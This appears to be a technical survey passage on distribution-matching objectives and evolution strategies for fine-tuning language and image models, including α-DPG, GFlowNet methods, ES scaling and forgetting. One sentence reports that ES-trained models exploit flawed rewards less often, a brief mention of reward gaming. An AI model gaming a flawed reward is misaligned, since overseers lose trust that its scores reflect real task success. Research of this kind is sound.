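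Forward KL works because it averages over the target's outputs, so wrong outputs, which have zero probability under the target, add nothing to the sum. The forward KL from the filtered model to the tilted distribution falls from 0.31 at β = 1 to 0.13 at β = 0.5 and about 0.00005 at β = 0.1.

If a model could match the target exactly, minimising any sensible divergence would give the same distribution, but often it can't. To write filtered text one token at a time, a model has to multiply the base probability of each token by the chance that the base model would then finish correctly, and renormalise. For a long proof, the model must accurately predict the chance of success at every step. Dymetman cites proofs that, even for some simple checkers, no ordinary language model can match the filtered model.

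Which imperfect model is best depends on the choice of divergence. In Dymetman's example, one candidate is right 93% of the time, with its correct outputs in the same proportions as the filtered model's. Another is right 98% of the time but gives y₃ a probability of 0.88. Under forward KL, the first, more varied model is much better, with a divergence of 0.07 against 0.91. Under reward with a KL penalty, the second is better whenever β is below about 0.064, a range that includes common settings. Researchers disagree about how much this explains the loss of variety in practice.

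### Distributional policy gradients

Imitation on accepted samples from the base model already minimises forward KL to the filtered model, but it wastes the rejected samples and can overfit a fixed pool. Distributional policy gradients (DPG), which Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman applied to language models in 2021, sample from the current model instead and correct for the difference with a weight. The gradient of the forward KL is

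−E[ (target(y)/π(y) − 1) · ∇log π(y) ], with y drawn from the current model π

The update is a policy gradient that uses the ratio target(y)/π(y) as the reward and subtracts a baseline of 1. As the model improves, more of its samples pass the checker, and each update can use new ones.

As with imitation, the first step is the same as in ordinary reward training, but later steps differ. Suppose the model in the five-output example has drifted to probabilities of 0.05, 0.70, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05. The ratio is then 4 for y₁ but only 0.63 for y₂, so y₂ has a weight of −0.37 after the baseline is subtracted. DPG therefore makes y₂ less likely, even though it is a correct output, because the model gives it more probability than the target does, whereas an ordinary policy gradient would keep reinforcing it.

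Go and colleagues generalised the method in 2023 to all f-divergences, a family of measures with the form

D(π || target) = Σ target(y) · f( π(y)/target(y) )

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. In f-DPG, the quantity that takes the place of the reward, called a pseudo-reward, is −f′(π(y)/target(y)). Forward KL corresponds to f(t) = −log t + t − 1 and gives back DPG. Reverse KL corresponds to f(t) = t · log t − t + 1 and has the pseudo-reward log(target(y)/π(y)), which is minus infinity for any output outside the target.

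### Between the two directions

Kruszewski and colleagues use the α-divergences, a subfamily that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL as α approaches 1. The pseudo-reward is

( (target(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1 ) / (1 − α)

A wrong output has a target(y)/π(y) ratio of zero, so its pseudo-reward is −1/(1 − α). This is −1 at α = 0, −2 at α = 0.5 and −1,000 at α = 0.999. For correct outputs, the pseudo-reward approaches log(target(y)/π(y)) as α approaches 1, which stays finite. Raising α therefore puts more weight on avoiding errors and less on matching the target's proportions among correct outputs.

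Their method, α-DPG, drops the division by 1 − α, limits the result to a maximum M, and subtracts the average of the other samples for the same prompt. For the drifted model, subtracting the exact average gives these weights:

| Output | Model | Target | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.05 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| y₂ | 0.70 | 0.44 | −0.37 | −0.09 | 0.10 |
| y₃ | 0.15 | 0.36 | 1.40 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
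| y₄, y₅ | 0.05 each | 0 | −1.00 | −0.89 | −0.90 |

At α = 0.999, every correct output has almost the same weight, as in REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward. At lower values, rare correct outputs gain the most weight. In experiments on Lean proofs, lowering α accordingly improved coverage but reduced precision.

At the REINFORCE end, the base model no longer defines the target. According to Huang and colleagues, an ideal update with a 0/1 reward multiplies the probabilities of all correct outputs by the same factor, so the implicit target is the current model restricted to its correct outputs. If real training changes the proportions among those outputs, the target changes too, and nothing restores the original proportions.

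Conditional KL regularisation penalises only that shift. For each correct sample, it computes log(π(y)/base(y)) and subtracts the average of this quantity over the correct samples in the group. It then multiplies the result by a coefficient and subtracts it from the reward. Suppose a group from the drifted model contains y₁ and y₂ once each. Their log ratios are −0.69 and 1.16, so after centring, y₁ gets a bonus proportional to 0.93 and y₂ gets an equal penalty. If all correct outputs become more likely by the same factor, there is no penalty. In GRPO training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, this penalty with a coefficient of 1 preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as ordinary KL with a coefficient of 0.3, and accuracy was consistently higher.

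### Estimating the normalising constant

To compute the ratio target(y)/π(y), α-DPG needs the normalising constant, which for the filtered model is the base model's success rate on the prompt. Kruszewski and colleagues estimate it by averaging base(y) · R(y)/π(y) over the existing samples. Dividing by π(y) corrects for the samples having come from the current model rather than the base model. They also set a minimum of 0.0001 for the estimate.

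Training with a constant computed in advance from 128 base-model samples showed no clear advantage over using only four samples per prompt. Both are small samples for a hard prompt. If the base model solves a prompt 1% of the time, four base-model samples contain no success 96% of the time, and even with 128 samples, the typical error in the estimated success rate is almost as large as the rate itself.

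One reason may be that errors partly cancel when the constant and the weights come from the same samples. The ratios in a group with at least one success then average exactly 1. If one sample out of four is correct, its ratio is 4, even if the estimate of the constant is far off. If none is correct, all four weights are equal and the baseline removes them. The experiment is also an easy test, because the base model solved about 55% of the test problems on the first attempt. It provides little evidence about prompts where success is rare, which is where coverage matters most.

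Low values of α also cause problems with long texts. As with stale samples, a 1% difference per token compounds to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. Suppose two of four samples are correct and one has a ratio 21,000 times as large as the other's. At α = 0, the sample with the larger ratio gets a pseudo-reward of about 3 and the other, more common correct answer gets about −1, the same as a wrong answer. At α = 0.999, their pseudo-rewards differ by only 0.01.

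Kruszewski and colleagues report that training is unstable at α of 0.5 or below unless they cap the pseudo-reward, which they do at M = 10. When the constant is computed from the same group of four samples, no ratio can exceed 4, so the cap should matter mainly for larger groups, for constants from another source, or after the model has moved away from the samples. Where the cap applies, it weakens the boost to rare correct outputs, which forward KL is supposed to protect. Khalifa and colleagues instead controlled the noise by sampling from an older copy of the model and replacing it only when the new version seemed closer to the target, but this requires keeping a second model in memory.

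### GFlowNets and trajectory balance

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, learn the same constant, Z. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced them in 2021 for objects built in steps, such as molecules. The name comes from picturing probability as a fluid. A total flow of Z enters at the empty object and divides at every choice, and training adjusts the divisions until the flow reaching each finished object y equals its reward R(y). The probability of generating y is then R(y)/Z, which matches the target of probability proportional to reward.

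Researchers usually train these networks on language tasks with the trajectory-balance loss, which Malkin and colleagues published in 2022. A text has only one order of tokens, so the loss takes a simple form:

( log Z + log π(y) − log R(y) )²

If it is zero for every output, then π(y) = R(y)/Z. A reward of 0 would make the logarithm infinite, and the target has the trouble with padded proofs, so versions for language models replace R(y) with base(y) · exp(R(y)/β):

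( log Z + log[ π(y)/base(y) ] − R(y)/β )²

This is zero for every output only when the model equals the tilted distribution. In the five-output example at β = 1, log Z is 0.62. Before training, the expression inside the square is −0.38 for correct outputs and 0.62 for wrong ones, so minimising the loss shifts probability from wrong outputs to correct ones. At zero loss, the correct outputs have a total probability of 0.73.

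Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, applied this loss to long written reasoning. A small three-layer network predicts log Z from the language model's representation of the prompt and trains along with the language model. They present the method as an alternative to reward maximisation, which they say leads models to neglect less common but valid reasoning.

With fresh samples from the current model, the gradient of the trajectory-balance loss points, on average, in the same direction as the gradient of the reverse KL to the target. Maximising reward with a KL penalty also minimises that reverse KL, so both methods train the model toward the same tilted distribution. Both differ more from reward training with little or no penalty than from each other.

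FlowRL also divides log[π(y)/base(y)] in the loss by the text's length, because log-probabilities summed over thousands of tokens made gradients explode. This changes the target. If every output has L tokens, the loss is zero for a tilted distribution with β/L in place of β. Zhu and colleagues use a value equivalent to β = 0.067 (they write β for what is 1/β here). For outputs of 1,000 tokens, β/L is 0.000067, so the target is practically the filtered model. The pull toward the base model is therefore very weak, and the target alone is unlikely to explain any extra variety.

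### Removing the learned constant

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *GFlowRL* that FlowRL's training was very unstable. In a run of 421 steps, the gradient norm exceeded one million on 55 steps and once reached about 10¹⁷, while GRPO's averaged 0.24. They attribute this to the network that predicts log Z, which starts from random values and has only a few hundred steps to learn a complicated quantity. The language model, by contrast, is already extensively pretrained and needs only small adjustments.

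One experiment tested whether the learned constant was useful by replacing it with random numbers. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 36.2% with random numbers and 35.6% with the learned constant. This is less surprising than the paper suggests, because with fresh samples the constant acts as a baseline, so a bad value only adds noise.

GFlowRL instead estimates the constant from the group of samples. For each sample, it computes R(y)/β − log[π(y)/base(y)], which would equal log Z for every output if the model matched the target. It averages these values over the group to get an estimate, which training treats as fixed. The method also limits large mismatches between a sample and the target. Without this limit, average accuracy fell from 40.9% to 37.0%.

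The table shows results for 7-billion-parameter models. The mathematics column gives average accuracy in per cent. Codeforces is a site for programming contests. For the last column, a language model judged how much the solutions differed, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Mathematics | Codeforces rating | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0 | 887 | – |
| PPO | 32.0 | 1403 | 1.15 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 1314 | 1.21 |
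| FlowRL | 35.6 | 1549 | 2.64 |
| GFlowRL | 40.9 | 1646 | 3.93 |

Zhu and colleagues report that a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% on the mathematics tests with FlowRL, 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO. The comparison may overstate FlowRL's advantage, because the baselines look weak. GRPO lowered the larger model's score on one of the six tests, Minerva, from 27.0% to 19.0%. FlowRL's gains were also uneven. On problems from the 2023 AMC, another American competition, the smaller model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO.

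The same caution applies to GFlowRL. In their mathematics comparison, Liu and colleagues report the same PPO, GRPO and FlowRL figures as Zhu and colleagues, so they seem to have reused the earlier results instead of rerunning the baselines.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from distribution matching. Subtracting the group mean turns GFlowRL's update into something close to GRPO with log[π(y)/base(y)] subtracted from the reward, and Liu and colleagues note the resemblance to GRPO's baseline. Shah and colleagues found that subtracting this term from the reward was the best way to apply the KL penalty in ordinary reward training. When Liu and colleagues varied the strength of the tilt 15-fold in shorter runs, average accuracy stayed between 36.4% and 38.2%, which is expected if dividing by length has already brought the target close to the filtered model. The other differences,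 such as the limit on large mismatches, may matter as much as the target.

The evidence for better stability is stronger. FlowRL failed to converge on two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, while GFlowRL trained without trouble. On the 30-billion-parameter model, GFlowRL averaged 78.3% on mathematics, against 75.8% for GRPO. On the 235-billion-parameter model, it averaged 83.4% after 30 training steps, against 82.4% for GRPO after 100.

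### Targets for categories of output

A developer may care more about the mix of texts a model produces than about the probability of each text. For example, a company generating training data might want equal shares of solutions in five programming languages. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) lets the user specify such a mix. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, sorts them into categories, and rewards each answer according to how its category's share compares with the target. The method has to estimate only a handful of shares, and the target does not involve an unknown normalising constant.

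They derive a different reward from each divergence. In a group of 16 answers with a target share of 0.20 per category, the rewards are:

| | Formula | 2 of 16 answers | 1 of 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | target − share | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Forward KL | target/share − 1 | 0.60 | 2.20 |
| Reverse KL | log(target/share) | 0.47 | 1.16 |

Squared distance barely changes as a category becomes rare, while forward KL changes sharply. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average and treats them symmetrically, was also tested.

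In the experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model solved mathematics problems in five human languages or programming problems in five programming languages. It started out using all five about equally. Training on correctness alone made it use mostly Chinese on one set of mathematics problems, Spanish on another, and Python for programming. Training with any of the four divergences brought the shares close to equal. With a harder target that gave two of the languages no share, squared distance did worst on all three datasets.

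Reverse KL came closest to the target in five of six comparisons, after a small adjustment to remove the zero probabilities that would make it infinite. In a separate test where every valid choice counted as correct, forward KL did best. The usual advice to prefer forward KL for variety therefore doesn't necessarily apply to targets defined by categories and combined with a reward for correctness.

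Controlling the mix of answers reduced accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points compared with training on correctness alone. Some of that loss is unavoidable if the target moves answers away from the languages in which the model works best. Kulkarni and colleagues also found runs in which a requested category fell below 2% of answers. Once every answer in a group belongs to the same category, they all get the same reward for the mix. The baseline cancels that reward, so training cannot bring the missing category back.

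## Perturbing the model's parameters

The methods described so far rely on sampling for variety, and they stall when every sampled answer to a prompt earns the same score. Evolution strategies (ES) instead add random noise to the model's parameters, score each noisy copy, and move the parameters toward the copies that scored well. A model that always gives the same wrong answer may give a different one once its parameters shift slightly.

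ES doesn't use backpropagation, so training doesn't have to store gradients or the intermediate results needed to compute them. It needs only one score per noisy copy of the model, and that score can be an average over a batch of prompts. A policy gradient relies on a random choice at every token, so a 1,000-token answer contains 1,000 random choices that share one score. ES draws its noise once per copy, so a single draw accounts for the whole answer, however long it is. But that draw has as many components as the model has parameters, which can be billions.

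### The gradient of a smoothed reward

Let F(θ) be the average reward of a model with parameters θ. ES maximises the average of F over noisy copies of the model:

F_σ(θ) = E[ F(θ + σε) ]

Here ε contains an independent standard normal number for each parameter, and σ sets the size of the noise. This average changes smoothly with θ even where F jumps.

The derivation mirrors that of the policy gradient, with noisy models in place of sampled outputs. A noisy copy θ′ = θ + σε comes from a normal distribution p centred on θ. Only p depends on θ, so the same rule about the gradient of a logarithm gives

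∇F_σ(θ) = E[ F(θ′) · ∇log p(θ′) ]

The logarithm of the normal density is −|θ′ − θ|²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to θ is (θ′ − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Therefore

∇F_σ(θ) = (1/σ) · E[ F(θ + σε) · ε ]

To estimate the gradient of the expected score, we draw some noise vectors, multiply each by the score of the model it perturbs, take the mean and divide by the noise scale σ. We never differentiate the reward or the network. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that the formula holds even for discontinuous rewards.

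In the five-output example, smoothing produces a gradient that training can use. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable output, the base model answers y₄ or y₅ and scores 0. A tiny change to the logits doesn't change this score, so the reward's gradient is zero. If we add noise with σ = 0.1 to each logit, about 8% of the noisy copies answer correctly, nearly all of them with y₂. In those copies the noise has, on average, raised the logit of y₂ by 0.15 and lowered those of y₄ and y₅ by 0.07 each. Moving the logits in the direction of this average noise therefore makes y₂ more likely relative to the two wrong outputs.

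### One training step

Until recently, researchers used ES mainly on networks with a few million parameters or fewer. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied it to all the parameters of language models with billions. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw 30 random seeds. A random number generator can reproduce the same noise from its seed at any time, so the noise itself, which is as large as the model, doesn't have to stay in memory.
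2. For each seed, generate the noise layer by layer and add it to the parameters in place. Let the noisy model answer the training prompts, record its average score, and subtract the same noise again.
3. As in GRPO, normalise the scores by their mean and standard deviation to get a value z for each noisy copy.
4. Regenerate each noise vector and add the weighted sum (α/N) · Σ z · ε to the parameters, where N is the number of copies and the step size α absorbs the factor 1/σ.

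The copies answer by greedy decoding, so differences between their scores come from the parameters rather than random sampling. The normalisation makes the step independent of the reward's scale. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that the normalisation raised the training reward throughout a run. Another common refinement, scoring both θ + σε and θ − σε and using the difference, gave no benefit in their test on school mathematics. The two copies' answers often diverge after a few tokens, so their scores are too weakly correlated for subtraction to cancel much noise.

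Skipping backpropagation also frees computation for more samples. When Ba and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation, ES could use 32 noisy copies of the model, while GRPO used eight answers per prompt.

### Results on Countdown

Qiu and colleagues tested ES mainly on Countdown, a task in which the model uses arithmetic to make a target number from given numbers. For example, it can make 26 from 3, 5 and 7 as 3 · 7 + 5. They trained seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On average, ES raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, PPO by 17.9, and GRPO by 21.3 or 21.4 depending on the group size. The smallest model reached 14.4% with ES but 0.3% with PPO or GRPO. In most cases, ES matched the other methods with less than a fifth as many scored samples.

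They tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model but used the same ES settings for all of them, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour ES. But later experiments haven't reproduced the margin. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared the same ES code with GRPO from a different software library, and GRPO did better in seven of eight comparisons. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) got better results from ES than from GRPO on all four tasks after 300 steps, though after 100 steps ES was almost seven points behind in chemistry. The table gives accuracies in per cent. GSM8K is a collection of school mathematics problems.

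| Source | Model | Task | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Countdown | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| Hoy and colleagues, 300 steps | Qwen3-4B | Countdown | 78.6 | 74.5 |
| Ba and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 73.2 | 78.1 |
| Ba and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 81.6 | 84.7 |
| Ba and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 91.0 | 92.3 |

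The large lead in the original experiment is therefore probably due in large part to the particular versions of PPO and GRPO it used. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version still reports that ES can outperform "established RL implementations". But Cognizant's *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026), an update from the lab behind the paper, describes ES only as competitive with PPO and GRPO on mathematics. It also reports improvements on Sudoku and on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

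ES's advantage in consistency between runs did reappear. In three runs by Hoy and colleagues, ES reached 74.5% on Countdown with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, while GRPO reached 69.2% with a standard deviation of 4.9. Supporters of ES also say that models trained with it exploit flawed rewards less often, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reports that they solve more problems when given many attempts.

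### Making the perturbations cheaper

Graphics processors work fastest when many inputs pass through the same weight matrix, because the processor loads the matrix only once. In ES, each noisy copy of the model has its own matrices, so with many copies the processor spends most of its time loading weights. This is tolerable with 30 copies that each answer hundreds of prompts, but not with thousands of copies.

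Sarkar and colleagues solve this with a method called EGGROLL, which builds the noise for each matrix from two much smaller ones. For a weight matrix M with m rows and n columns, the noise is

E = A · Bᵀ / √r

where A has m rows, B has n rows, and both have only r columns. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, but at r = 1 its noise takes only 8,192 random numbers. The output of the noisy layer for an input x is

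(M + σE)x = Mx + (σ/√r) · A(Bᵀx)

The first term uses the same M for every copy, so the processor can compute it for all of them in one batch, and the second term adds little extra computation. For models with billions of parameters and large populations, this makes training about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES and up to 91% as fast as generating text alone.

Each perturbation is restricted to rank r, but the update is a weighted sum of the perturbations from N copies of the model, so its rank can be as high as N · r. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the difference from ordinary ES shrinks in proportion to 1/r, and that even at r = 1 the update approaches the true ES gradient as the model grows.

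EGGROLL can give every generated answer its own perturbation. With populations of up to about a million, Sarkar and colleagues trained a small recurrent language model from scratch using only integer arithmetic. The model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a Transformer trained by backpropagation with plain stochastic gradient descent. This is a weak baseline, because Transformers usually train much better with adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Sarkar and colleagues also describe EGGROLL as competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks.

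### Why thirty perturbations can be enough

A random direction in a space of four billion dimensions is almost exactly perpendicular to the gradient. Thirty such directions seem to contain too little information to improve a model, and earlier work used populations of a thousand or more on far smaller networks.

Hoy and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the reward rises at a constant slope in one direction. After one update, the average squared movement in any unrelated direction is α²/N. Along the slope it is

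(α²/N) · (1 + (N + 1) · s)

where s is the share of the variation in scores that the slope explains. With N = 30 and s = 1, the squared movement is 32 times as large along the slope, so the step is nearly six times as long there as in any other single direction. The number of parameters doesn't affect this ratio. Movements along the slope also keep adding up, while those in other directions partly cancel. After 100 steps, ES has moved about 55 times as far along the slope as in any unrelated direction.

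But there are billions of those unrelated directions, so together they account for nearly all of the distance. The parameters move along them in a random walk, so the total squared distance after T steps should be about α² · T · d/N, where d is the number of parameters. For the four-billion-parameter model in the experiments, with α = 0.00075, the predicted distance is 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, and the measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO reached similar accuracy on single tasks but moved the parameters a distance of only 1.0 after the first task and 1.8 after all four.

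ES can therefore work with few perturbations if most directions hardly affect the reward. In support of this, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that a few directions account for most of the improvement in fine-tuning. Hoy and colleagues also averaged the ES and GRPO models in various proportions and found no sharp drop in accuracy, so the directions that separate the two models matter little for the tasks.

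### Random guesses near a pretrained model

Another explanation is that good solutions are common near the model's starting parameters. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured how often this alone improved performance on a task. The share of perturbations that improved performance rose steadily with model size. Most of the improved copies got better at one task and worse at others. Gan and Isola call a neighbourhood dense with these task experts a thicket.

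RandOpt makes up to 5,000 copies of the model with random noise added to their parameters, scores them all on a small set of problems, keeps the best 50, and answers new questions by majority vote. It makes no successive updates, so training takes minutes with enough processors. With equal training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES, but it uses 50 times as much computation to answer each question.

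The vote explains much of the result. The single best copy did substantially worse than 50 copies voting, and voting also raised a small ES-trained model's score on GSM8K from 42.6% to 61.2%. Part of the gain was superficial. When RandOpt brought a 3-billion-parameter model to 86.7% on GSM8K, 19.0 points came from putting answers in the format the checker required and 12.3 from solving problems the original model had got wrong. Formatting also accounted for a large part of GRPO's gain.

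Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains without changing the weights. They froze the model and gave each copy a random bias for every token in the vocabulary, then added these biases to the output logits at every step and for every prompt. Selection and voting stayed the same. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for perturbing the weights with the same number of copies.

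The difference between the two kinds of noise is smaller than this comparison suggests. In the table, picking from 5,000 copies with weight noise worked nearly as well as picking from 1,000 with logit biases.

| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.6 | 87.5 | 63.3 |
| Weight noise, 5,000 copies, best 50 vote | 91.7 | 89.8 | 80.7 |
| Logit biases, 1,000 copies, best 50 vote | 90.7 | 91.9 | 81.3 |
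| Ordinary sampling, 50 answers vote | 92.1 | 89.4 | 77.7 |
| Average of selected weights, no vote | 68.4 | 87.6 | 62.0 |

In a larger comparison with 5,000 copies for both methods, the difference was not statistically significant in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each method did better in three of the other six. Ordinary sampling with a vote also did nearly as well on this model, though selecting good copies first helped on weaker models. Dufour and colleagues conclude that the gains come from varied answers, selection and voting, and don't require experts hidden in the weights.

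This doesn't show that logit biases could replace ES, because ES produces a single model that answers without a vote. The method in the last row of the table, averaging the weights of good random copies, is much like taking one ES step, and it achieved almost nothing. The gains from ES must therefore come mostly from repeating the step hundreds of times.

Some random changes to the weights may work because they happen to produce a suitable shift that is the same for every input. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, found that most of what fine-tuning adds is constant in this way. Training a single constant vector per layer gave an average accuracy of 74.6% over 17 tasks and 18 models, compared with 74.5% for LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method with far more trainable parameters, and 62.0% without training. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model,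 the constant vectors contain about 40,000 numbers. In their experiments on nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language, random search never found an improvement where the range of workable shifts was narrowest, but found one in 17% of cases where it was widest. The 17 tasks mostly have short labelled answers, so long reasoning may need more than a constant shift.

If larger models have more good solutions nearby, ES should also need fewer copies to train them. Ba and colleagues tested this on GSM8K. After 300 updates, using 16 copies instead of 64 lowered the reward by 0.035 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but by only 0.005 and 0.003 for models with 1.5 and 3 billion. The larger models had less room to improve because their rewards were already around 0.84 and 0.90, so the result supports the idea only modestly.

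### Whether ES damages other skills

ES initially seemed good at preserving a model's other abilities. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give shorter answers, ES reached a reward of 0.919 with a KL divergence of 0.81 from the original model. GRPO reached 0.911 with a divergence of 1.59, even though only GRPO's objective penalised divergence.

In January 2026, Abdi and colleagues reported the opposite. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 200 Countdown problems and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. With ES, the Countdown score was near its maximum after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. They attributed the decline to the size of the parameter changes, which after 500 steps were about a thousand times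 as large with ES as with GRPO. The test used one model, one training task and one measure of the skills the model already had.

Hoy and colleagues responded in April with a broader test. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension in turn, with 200 examples of each. With 300 ES steps per task, performance on the earlier tasks clearly deteriorated. They describe performance with 100 steps as comparatively stable, but accuracy on Countdown still fell from 74.5% after training on that task to 64.9% at the end, while under GRPO it rose slightly from 69.2% to 70.5%. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it fell from 37.4% to 20.3% with ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% with GRPO.

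They also tested the Qwen model on skills that none of the tasks had trained. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, ES lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, ES raised the score by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3. Under their random-walk theory, ES could cause losses like the one on MMLU because it drifts along all the directions that don't affect the training task, and some of those may matter for other skills. When they moved the trained model's parameters further in the direction ES had taken, its scores on the untrained skills fell about as fast as when they moved them in a random direction.

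Ba and colleagues published a more favourable result in August. They trained three models on GSM8K and a fourth on harder mathematics problems. The parameters moved 41 to 44 times as far with ES as with GRPO, but the models mostly kept their other skills. The table shows each model's single-attempt accuracy in per cent, averaged over five other tasks for the first three models and four for the last.

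| | Before training | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1 | 35.2 | 35.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.3 | 38.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 53.3 | 54.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.9 | 44.0 | 45.6 |

These results show that the parameters can move a long way without causing broad forgetting. GRPO still did slightly better for all four models, but Ba and colleagues rate ES higher because it did better when each model had many attempts.

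They attribute the earlier losses to overfitting on a small training set. That is plausible, since both earlier experiments used only 200 examples per task, but they didn't test it by varying only the number of examples. They trained the same model as Abdi and colleagues, among others, but on a different task and with different tests of older skills. The random-walk explanation doesn't depend on the size of the training set, and it fits the finding that 300 steps per task did more damage than 100.

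Ba and colleagues also argue that only a small part of the movement affects performance. Undoing the smallest 78% to 93% of the changes left accuracy on the training task broadly stable. This doesn't necessarily mean that ES had singled out a few important parameters. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the largest 7.5% of changes accounted for 64% of the distance, only slightly more than the 61% or so expected from a pure random walk.

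If random drift does cause the losses, reducing the distance the parameters drift should limit them. By the distance formula, quadrupling the population or using a quarter of the steps would halve that distance. In the HellaSwag experiment, stopping at about 200 steps would have avoided the later losses while barely lowering the Countdown score.

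## Approximating the reward gradient, or searching a frozen generator

A policy gradient needs the probability of each sampled output, or of the random choices that led to it. Some of the fastest image generators provide neither. A one-step generator turns random noise into an image in one pass through the network, and a few-step generator takes a handful of passes. The noise fully determines the image, so computing the image's probability would require accounting for all the noise that leads to it. Black and colleagues got around a similar problem by treating each denoising step as a random decision, but a one-step generator has no intermediate steps. A few-step generator can be given added randomness, but in toy experiments in *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference*, policy gradients did much worse with few steps than with many.

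Evolution strategies would still work, since they need only scores, but they don't use the fact that the pixels vary smoothly with the parameters. Backpropagation can therefore compute how to change the parameters, given the direction in which the image should change. The reward doesn't provide that direction, so several methods estimate it. Others leave the parameters fixed and search for good outputs.

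The straight-through and Gumbel-softmax estimators, which date from the 2010s, address the opposite case of discrete outputs and a differentiable reward.

### Learning a differentiable substitute

One can train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the reward from the image, then backpropagate through the surrogate. The black-box reward only supplies the surrogate's training labels. *TDM-R1* (2026) does this for a few-step generator, with rewards such as people's yes-or-no verdicts and the number of objects in an image. It trains the surrogate separately from the generator and also derives a reward for each generation step. The paper reports state-of-the-art results for models with 0.6 to 6 billion parameters, including on measures that training didn't target.

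A surrogate can be badly wrong where it has no data. Suppose images differ in a single property x and the true reward is −(x − 1)², which peaks at x = 1. If the generator currently produces values between −0.5 and 0.5, a straight line fitted to their scores has a slope of 2. Following the line raises the true reward until x = 1, but at x = 3 the line predicts a reward of about 5 when the true reward is −4. Updating the surrogate during training with scores for newly generated images limits such errors but requires more reward calls. Without these updates, training can push the generator toward images whose reward the surrogate overestimates.

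The relationship between a generator's input noise and the score of its output can be too hard to learn from a small number of scores. *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* drops surrogate models that predict the score from the noise, because they added little when reward calls were limited.

### Estimating the gradient from noisy copies

Another option is to measure the reward's slope around each image. The few-step method from the variational-inference paper, called FAV, has a black-box form that scores slightly altered copies of an image x:

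gradient ≈ average of [ (R(x + ηu) − R(x − ηu)) / (2η) ] · u

Here u is a random direction with standard normal components and η is a small step. This method is much like evolution strategies, but it adds the noise to the output instead of the parameters. In one experiment the average covers 16 directions, so each image takes 32 reward calls.

The estimate is very noisy in high dimensions. For a smooth reward, an estimate from 16 directions has a typical cosine similarity with the true gradient of 0.14 in 768 dimensions, but only 0.016 in 65,536 dimensions, the size of the noise input to the image generator SDXL-Lightning. FAV therefore perturbs a compact representation of the image where it can, and otherwise perturbs the compressed image that the generator produces before decoding it into pixels. Averaging over many training images also cancels some of the noise.

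FAV then moves each image in a combined direction: up the estimated gradient, toward similar images from the original generator, and away from the current generator's other images. The last two components make the target the tilted distribution instead of the single highest-scoring image. Finally, FAV trains the generator to turn the same noise into the moved image.

With a four-step generator and rewards for large or small JPEG files, black-box FAV achieved higher rewards than Flow-GRPO in the same computing time. The comparison puts Flow-GRPO at a disadvantage, because it had to treat the generator's few large jumps as if they were small steps along a continuous path.

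### Moving samples toward better ones

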